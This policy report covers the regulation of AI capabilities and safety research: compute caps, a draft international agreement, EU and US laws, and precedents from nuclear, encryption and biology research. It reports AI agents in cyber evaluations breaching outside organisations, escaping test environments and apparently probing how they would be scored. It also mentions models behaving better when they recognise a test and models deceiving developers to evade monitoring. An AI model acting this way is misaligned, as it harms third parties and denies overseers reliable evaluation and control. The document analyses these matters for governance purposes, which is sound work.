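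Passing the available tests may be weak evidence that a model is safe. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model built for long tasks. They saw failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on those failures, and restored limited access. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases call for tracking this, according to 卜.

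Safety cases have also become paperwork in other industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. They missed the fire hazard that a careful study should have found. An AI safety case may have to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so there would be no operating record like the Nimrod's, which covered more than 30 years of flying.

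A regulator could judge the quality of the research instead of counting tests, but the usual measures are poor. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Those figures suggest that other researchers pay attention to safety work, but they don't show that it makes models safer. Hidden-flaw exercises like the one at Anthropic are more informative, because the organisers know what the flaw is. An inspector could plant a flaw in a model and see whether the company's safety team finds it. The usefulness of the result would still depend on whether planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

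### Safety tests that reached outside organisations

Some safety research is itself dangerous. Evaluators test whether a model can break into computer systems by giving it a target and letting it try. The target must be realistic and the test isolated, but in 2026 several companies failed to isolate their tests.

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Mediafax also lists Meta among the companies whose models escaped controlled test environments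 that summer.

On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out, to find gaps in its defences. A company learns less about what its newest models can do while it isn't running cyber evaluations. Using strong models to attack the defences is also a hazardous test, though it may prevent a worse accident.

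These incidents happened before or apart from any public release, so a law covering only released models would not have prevented them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. A government could require testers to use isolated networks, have a second team check the isolation, and promptly warn anyone affected. Such rules would be easier to enforce than most rules on research because few organisations can run these tests on frontier models, the hazard is visible in the test plan, and evaluators have little to gain from an accident. A company in a hurry might still skip a check.

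### Whether to publish dangerous findings

A test that harms nobody can still produce dangerous information. Reporting that a model gives useful help with weapons alerts its developer, but may also show others what to ask for. To reduce this risk, the researchers who built WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge, removed sensitive questions before releasing it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the affected companies before publishing a way to get round models' safety rules in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They argued that the method was simple enough for any determined team to discover.

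People who favour openness add that other researchers can't check or build on a secret result, and that companies could call a finding hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. In computer security, researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a fault, allow time for a repair and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this custom may not suit AI. Manufacturers can usually fix software faults quickly, but some harmful uses of AI have no quick fix. For example, a developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

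The case for withholding is strongest when a finding gives attackers precise help and defenders can do little with it. Even then, researchers can publish that the danger exists and how serious it is, and give the details only to the developer, a government institute and other vetted experts. This needs clear rules about who counts as a vetted expert. OpenAI's dispute with its three former researchers was partly about that question, and the company whose models were under study made the decision.

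### The two kinds of research side by side

The first four rows of the table cover the properties that make an activity easy to regulate, and the other five cover what a government can do.

| | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | No for discovery, yes for the largest training runs | Few specialists and many occasional contributors; very few can test unreleased models |
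| Expensive, visible inputs | Often cheap to discover, expensive to use at scale | Often cheap, but access to leading models is scarce |
| Recognisable in advance | Large training runs are; new ideas mostly aren't | Hazardous tests are; useful research often isn't |
| Weak incentives to break rules | No, because better models earn money | Researchers mostly cooperate, but companies may do the minimum |
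| Forbid | Possible for large runs, hard for small experiments | Sensible only for a few hazardous tests |
| Attach conditions | Licences, monitoring, or safety cases before training | Isolated networks, incident reports, limits on publishing details |
| Require | Rarely needed, since companies do it anyway | Tests or minimum spending, with a risk of relabelling and box-ticking |
| Pay for | Common already; withdrawing money can slow a field | Grants and computing power, useful even if only some projects succeed |
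| Protect | Whistleblowers who report secret projects | Safe harbours for testers and protection for employees |

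## Limiting research by limiting computing power

Governments that want to slow capabilities research usually start with computing power, because chips are much easier to track than ideas. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration may not last, because China now makes some notable AI chips.

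Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system could do, but nobody can confidently predict that. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes another advantage of limiting compute: the rules affect large companies, which can best bear the cost, rather than ordinary users.

### What a cap can apply to

A government could cap a single training run, an organisation's total operations over a year, or the number of chips it owns.

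A cap on single runs hardly affects experiments, because most are far smaller than the runs that produce leading models. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete roughly 850 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each day without breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run. The cap would matter only when researchers wanted to test an idea on a very large model.

A cap on total operations would cover all 850 experiments, since each would use part of the company's allowance. The regulator would need complete records of what every chip did, and a company might set up a subsidiary to try to get a second allowance. Barnett's 2025 study of 36 innovations tested a similar cap, because it added up all the published experiments behind each innovation.

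A cap on chips limits how fast an organisation can compute, so it slows experiments along with all its other computing. Inspectors only have to count the hardware, but a researcher can still do a lot of computing by running a few chips for a long time.

Nobody knows how much research would slow down with fewer chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so taking away three quarters of a laboratory's research chips would only halve its pace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same assumption and shows why a cap should be a fixed amount rather than a share of a company's compute. In its scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute by then, so it can match the research of one at full speed by using an eighth of its compute instead of half.

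Governments could also stop production of new AI chips worldwide. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that rival countries could easily verify compliance with such a moratorium, because chip factories are large and nobody would have to monitor how existing chips were used.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit both training runs and unmonitored chips. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP, and prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments couldn't recall the ones that people had already downloaded, but they could try to prevent large modifications to them.

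To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to provide the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list, so this part of the compute rules would also restrict research.

Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if they worked on the same task. Companies could keep their data centres, but inspectors would monitor their use, for example with cameras and power measurements. Slow network cables could also help limit training, which, with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections between chips than inference does.

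The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a low-precision number format called FP8 and run at half their peak speed, which gives about 10^15 operations a second each:

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.3 days ≈ 10^22 FLOP

16 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2 years ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the approval threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold. Few developers would want to wait that long. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. In that time, the cluster's 16 H100s would perform less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

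Enforcing the limit would be hard. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. It predicts that if the thresholds fell, the search for hidden clusters would fail first, while governments could still track new chips and monitor declared sites. Using public sources, researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located the sites of only 15%. Governments could also use sales records, inspections and informants.

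### How better methods erode the limits

Suppose a dangerous capability needs a cluster of 100,000 H100s today, and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year. The time until 16 H100s are enough is

years = ln(100,000 / 16) / ln a

The table also gives the time until the cluster reaches two sizes at which it becomes harder to find.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
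|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

These figures assume that the training run always takes the same time, that methods keep improving at the same rate despite the limits, and that better methods help with this capability as much as with the capabilities researchers have measured. Because the figures are in H100-equivalents, they don't reflect improvements in chips, which would make a cluster of the same capacity cheaper and easier to hide.

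The 60-fold rate is probably too high for this example, because it describes catching up with existing models. If the limits worked, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so there would be nothing to copy.

Limits on training compute could weaken quickly for capabilities that already exist. One critic who thought MIRI's estimate was too high still expected somebody to match the benchmark score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within a year using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That model, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If that happened, training a model with that score would be monitored rather than prohibited under the draft agreement.

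Governments could respond by lowering the limits. The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if they could.

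### Training across many sites

A developer can also avoid a limit on clusters by spreading one training run over several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that combine their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that the companies have a reason to do this because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of spare electricity in each of several places than several gigawatts in one. Each of their data centres would still be large enough to detect.

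Training over the internet is harder to monitor but also much slower. Computers that train a model together normally exchange their results after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes up to 500 times less often. The model learns a little less from the same compute, and this penalty grows with the number of sites. Training across eight sites is like having 1.5 times less compute.

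As of December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. The compute used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

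That conclusion is less reassuring for the draft agreement, whose thresholds are far below the frontier. The largest runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, already within the range that would require approval. At its reported speed, the largest active network could reach the prohibited threshold in about 13 days.

A secret project could be much smaller. Eight groups of 16 H100s, costing about $4 million in total, could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, or about four and a half if they needed 1.5 times as much compute to make up for the loss. The draft would count the eight groups as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could do something similar with rented chips, dividing a run among cloud companies so that each part stays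 below the reporting threshold.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He warns that competent developers might disguise the traffic.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in a single pass. Every existing threshold regime it reviews counts training compute, and none places a duty on inference. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning or enlarging an existing model, or by reusing its parts.

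Large amounts of inference still need many chips, so limits on clusters could restrict some of it. But Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. If such a model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. He therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards.

If approaches other than today's neural networks needed only 16 H100s for dangerous work, they could weaken the thresholds even more.

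### Which losses of control governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| How reversible | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states lack deterrence and enforcement |
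| Difficult to reverse | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new chip production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods appear or inference scaling advances; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can run and copy itself without human help |

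These are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, a state's refusal to accept inspectors could last for decades, even though a new government could reverse it. But the losses that are hardest to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, other countries could not reliably check that no copies remained.

### The case against compute thresholds

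Caputo argues that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI relies on the idea that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. If that stops being true, compute thresholds will miss important models and more companies will be able to build them. He acknowledges that experts disagree about whether pre-training is reaching its limits. The draft agreement addresses part of his objection by counting post-training towards the threshold, but it would not cover extra compute used at inference. Caputo wants regulators to monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms as well.

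*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises American policy for defining frontier AI by training compute, cluster size and chip performance instead of by what systems do in real use. Effects in use are better evidence of danger, but a government can observe them only after a model has been trained, which is too late if the aim is to prevent the training of a dangerous model. A threshold can also serve as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely, in which case a mistake is less serious.

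The most sceptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* comes from a critic called Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing". He argues that governing AI in general would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The draft agreement partly reflects this concern, since it isn't meant to monitor home computers. But frontier training still takes place mostly in a small number of very large data centres, which governments could control without controlling every computer. Mueller's objection will become stronger as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

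### Research under compute limits alone

If governments adopted the draft's compute limits without any rule on research, much capabilities research could continue. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would be more than enough for work like the original transformer experiments. In monitored data centres, companies could run as many experiments below 10^22 FLOP as their chips allowed. Barnett (2025) also expects American export controls on chips to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for it.

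Researchers would no longer be able to test their ideas on the largest models, so they would struggle to tell which ideas work at scale. A fixed stock of chips would also limit how many experiments they could run at once. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too, so the same chips could support more research over time.

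In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that a chip production moratorium, if governments adopted it soon enough, might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on research. Four months later, the same three researchers helped write the draft agreement, which treats research restrictions as necessary. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after ten years a fixed stock of chips would be equivalent to a stock 59,000 times larger using today's algorithms. A delay of decades is therefore plausible only if algorithmic progress slows sharply once chip production stops.

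Limiting compute without restricting research would therefore delay advances in AI capabilities, probably by several years if governments enforced the limits well. The delay would be longer if most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, but there is little public evidence on whether it does. A government that needed a reliable delay of decades would have to restrict the research as well.

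## What the law reaches now and what past limits on research achieved

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States regulate models, products and large developers, not capabilities research itself. A government that wanted to limit the research would have to go well beyond these laws. The closest precedents are past limits on research in nuclear physics, encryption and biology.

### The European Union's research exemptions

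The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI in the European Union, wherever they are based, and to organisations there that use it. Article 2 contains two exemptions for research, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This exemption covers commercial as well as academic work, so a company can look for better training methods for years without having any obligations under the Act. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

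Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption continues while the AI is in use. One likely example is a model that Google DeepMind and a medical institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. A general chatbot that scientists use doesn't qualify, because research isn't its only purpose. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it rewrote other parts of Article 2 but left both exemptions unchanged.

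The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product research by scale and purpose. Under that law, scientific research is work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. If the same distinction were applied to AI, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, and finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product research.

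This comes close to separating safety research from capabilities research, and it has similar problems. Pistillo concedes that purpose alone leaves the line unclear and that scale is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. According to Interoperable Europe, an EU website, people affected by the Act have asked the Commission to clarify how the research exemptions work in practice.

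### Unreleased models under the EU Act

A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer normally must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

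It is disputed whether any of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act, but Pistillo argues that internal use can bring a model under it. Under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that guide its interpretation), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, and a company that wants a model to do real work usually builds it into a system with tools and permissions.

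The same recital weakens the argument. It excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that an AI system helping its researchers fits that description, though the claim would be harder to defend if the system were essential to building the next product. Pistillo regards the question as open. Even if the argument is right, the Act would require the company to assess and manage risks, but not to get permission for each experiment.

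If the company intends to release the model, some duties begin earlier. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is a milder successor to SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main duties as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

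SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU Act does. A large developer's framework has to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. The developer also has to report when a model deceives it to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company still doesn't need a licence to train the model or try a new method on it.

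A university group would almost never qualify. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take about 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *SB 53* may even help such a group, because it creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to expand "safe and equitable" research. A university could use such a cluster for capabilities research too.

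New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, with a similar revenue test. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, however, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois' SB 315 also regulates large developers rather than research as such, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary university group or require a frontier developer to get permission to experiment on an unreleased model.

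| Law | University research group | Frontier developer's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing before release; some duties if it releases a general-purpose model | Nothing for early research; duties during internal use are disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing below 10^26 FLOP | Framework covering internal use, risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing for ordinary academic research | Similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

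If a company found a way to train models with a third of the compute, none of these laws would require it to report the discovery itself. The state laws might stop applying to its next model, if the saving brought that model's training compute below 10^26 FLOP.

### Regulating companies instead of models

One way to close that gap is to regulate the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any developer that spends enough on AI research. Their sample law sets the threshold at $1 billion a year. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

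They first argue that training compute is a weak trigger for regulation. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute one model uses to write training data for another.

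Rules about individual models would not cover some dangers, such as a foreign government stealing a powerful training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. American law therefore regulates banks largely as firms and drugs largely as products.

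A disclosure rule could reach research more directly than current laws do. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it has found. Between reports, it might also have to disclose decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability, such as adopting a new form of training or algorithmic design. Officials would then learn of important methods before the company released a product that used them.

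Such a rule would also be harder to escape by relabelling research than a requirement to spend a minimum share on safety. A company that spends $10 billion a year on covered research would have to disguise more than $9 billion of it to fall below the threshold. It could try to divide the spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already treat related firms as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law.

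The rule's main weakness is that it covers only the richest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. The rule would also not cover university research, and even a covered company might not have thought the transformer worth reporting.

SB 53 covers developers that carry out a large training run, but many of its duties concern how the company manages risk. A government could go further by relying less on the compute threshold and asking about research methods as well as models. It would still be collecting information, which is much easier than stopping the research.

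### Nuclear secrecy

Governments and scientists have tried to stop or hide research before, and Scher and colleagues borrow from several of these attempts in their draft agreement. The best known began in early 1939, when Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and reported that each fission released several neutrons, which meant a chain reaction might be possible.

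The effort succeeded the following year, after an American journal published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium. Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent sensitive papers, and authors agreed to delay publication. One paper, in which Louis Turner proposed making a new element that could fuel a chain reaction, did not appear until 1946. American physicists also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could help control a reactor. German scientists had concluded from their own measurements that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

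In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign of secret work and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Spies later supplied details of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Congress turned wartime secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covers information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

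*The Progressive* tested the born-secret rule in 1979, when it planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, partly because wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeal court had ruled, so it is still unclear whether the rule is constitutional.

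Secrecy about nuclear weapons delayed determined rivals of the United States by a few years at most. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium have probably done more than secrecy to keep the number that low, because a country that understands the design still needs the material. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article.

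### Encryption

The United States also tried to control encryption, the use of mathematics to make messages unreadable to outsiders. For decades it listed encryption software with weapons, so exporting the software required a licence. Posting the code online could count as exporting it.

Until the late 1990s, American companies could usually get permission to export ordinary encryption products only if the products used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers. The companies complained that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere.

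The rules didn't keep strong encryption in the country. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so supporters exported the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

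Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it with its source code, the version of a program that people can read. The government told him he needed a licence. A trial judge ruled in his favour, and in 1999 two of the three judges on an appeal panel agreed. They held that source code can express ideas and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

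The full appeal court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, and the court never ruled. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit, because online shopping and banking needed strong encryption.

Export controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market products and left a weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

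### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

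Researchers generally complied, although nobody could force them to. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing the rules a few years later, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

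The pause lasted about eight months. The scientists who proposed it knew the experiments well, the field was small, and most of the researchers depended on public grants. They also expected to start again soon. Hardly anyone had to give up a product, since the biotechnology industry barely existed.

Once a biotechnology industry existed, the rules on recombinant DNA constrained research less. They bound researchers with NIH grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, the start-up Genentech and its partners used chemically synthesised DNA, which the strictest rules didn't cover. A rival team at Harvard wanted to use the human gene itself and had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. The difference did no known harm, but it shows how quickly a rule based on method can favour people who find a different one.

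### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In the controversial kind, scientists make dangerous viruses more harmful or easier to catch to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011, two teams announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

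In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that "could reasonably be anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects. Officials later exempted several, including work on MERS meant to help develop treatments.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system began to review the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. Only a handful of projects went through this review. Critics took that as a sign that the definition was too narrow or that officials weren't referring enough proposals. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. He also ordered them to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries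 such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the replacement policy.

These measures could stop particular projects quickly because the government was paying for them. They didn't bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. Applying them also required predicting an experiment's result, so officials and researchers argued for years about which work they covered.

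### How AI capabilities research compares

| Case | Few actors | Expensive, visible inputs | Recognisable in advance | Weak incentives to break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes at first | Yes: enrichment plants and reactors | Mostly | For companies, but not for states |
| Encryption | No | No: an ordinary computer was enough | Yes | No: customers wanted it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly: specialised laboratories | Yes, by the source and type of DNA | Yes, for a short pause |
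| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Yes: high-security laboratories | Partly | Mostly, since grants paid for it |

The largest AI training runs, like nuclear weapons programmes, need scarce equipment at large sites, and rival states have a strong reason to continue them. Governments could therefore control chips as they control uranium, but the controls would weaken if the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, as it may. The uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate. A stolen or published AI method is also more useful than a nuclear one to someone with ordinary equipment.

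Small-scale research on new methods is more like encryption, because many people can do it cheaply and the results are valuable and easy to copy. Encryption was easier to recognise, since officials could usually tell whether a program encrypted messages. If the government couldn't contain encryption, it would probably struggle to contain a good training method once it was published.

In AI, as in recombinant DNA research, prominent researchers have warned about their own field, and the size of the danger is uncertain. But the biologists had little money at stake and could agree on a short list of experiments to postpone. AI companies have billions invested, and no comparable list would cover most of the research that makes models more capable. Even so, a short voluntary pause by a few companies is more plausible than a long one by everyone.

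In both AI and gain-of-function research, it is hard to judge an experiment by its expected result, and some people claim that dangerous work also helps defenders. The difference in how the two fields are funded matters more for policy than these similarities. Governments fund much virus research, but companies fund most frontier AI research, so withdrawing grants for AI research would mainly affect universities.

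### When publishing research is protected speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI methods would also have to survive the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The judge in the *Progressive* case treated the hydrogen bomb article differently, partly because Congress had passed a law specifically covering nuclear secrets. No similar law covers AI methods.

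A law limiting large training runs would have a better chance in court than a law against explaining how to do one. The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects scientific experiments as such, and governments already regulate how laboratories handle viruses and radioactive material. Developers might argue that training a model is part of creating speech, and courts haven't settled the question.

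Computer code falls between the two because people can read it and machines can run it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a different appeal court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. Such a rule must serve a substantial government interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

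A paper explaining a new training method would probably get the strongest protection as speech. If the government banned the paper because readers might learn the method, it would be restricting speech for its content and would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Source code might get less protection when the government's concern is what the code does. The argument that a model's weights are speech seems weaker still, because they are billions of numbers that no person can usefully read. No court has given a general answer on whether weights are speech.

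National security can sometimes justify even a restriction on the content of speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on peaceful activities. But that ban applied to work done for particular groups and left people free to speak independently. A general ban on publishing methods would restrict much more speech, and the government would have trouble showing that any one efficiency improvement was dangerous.

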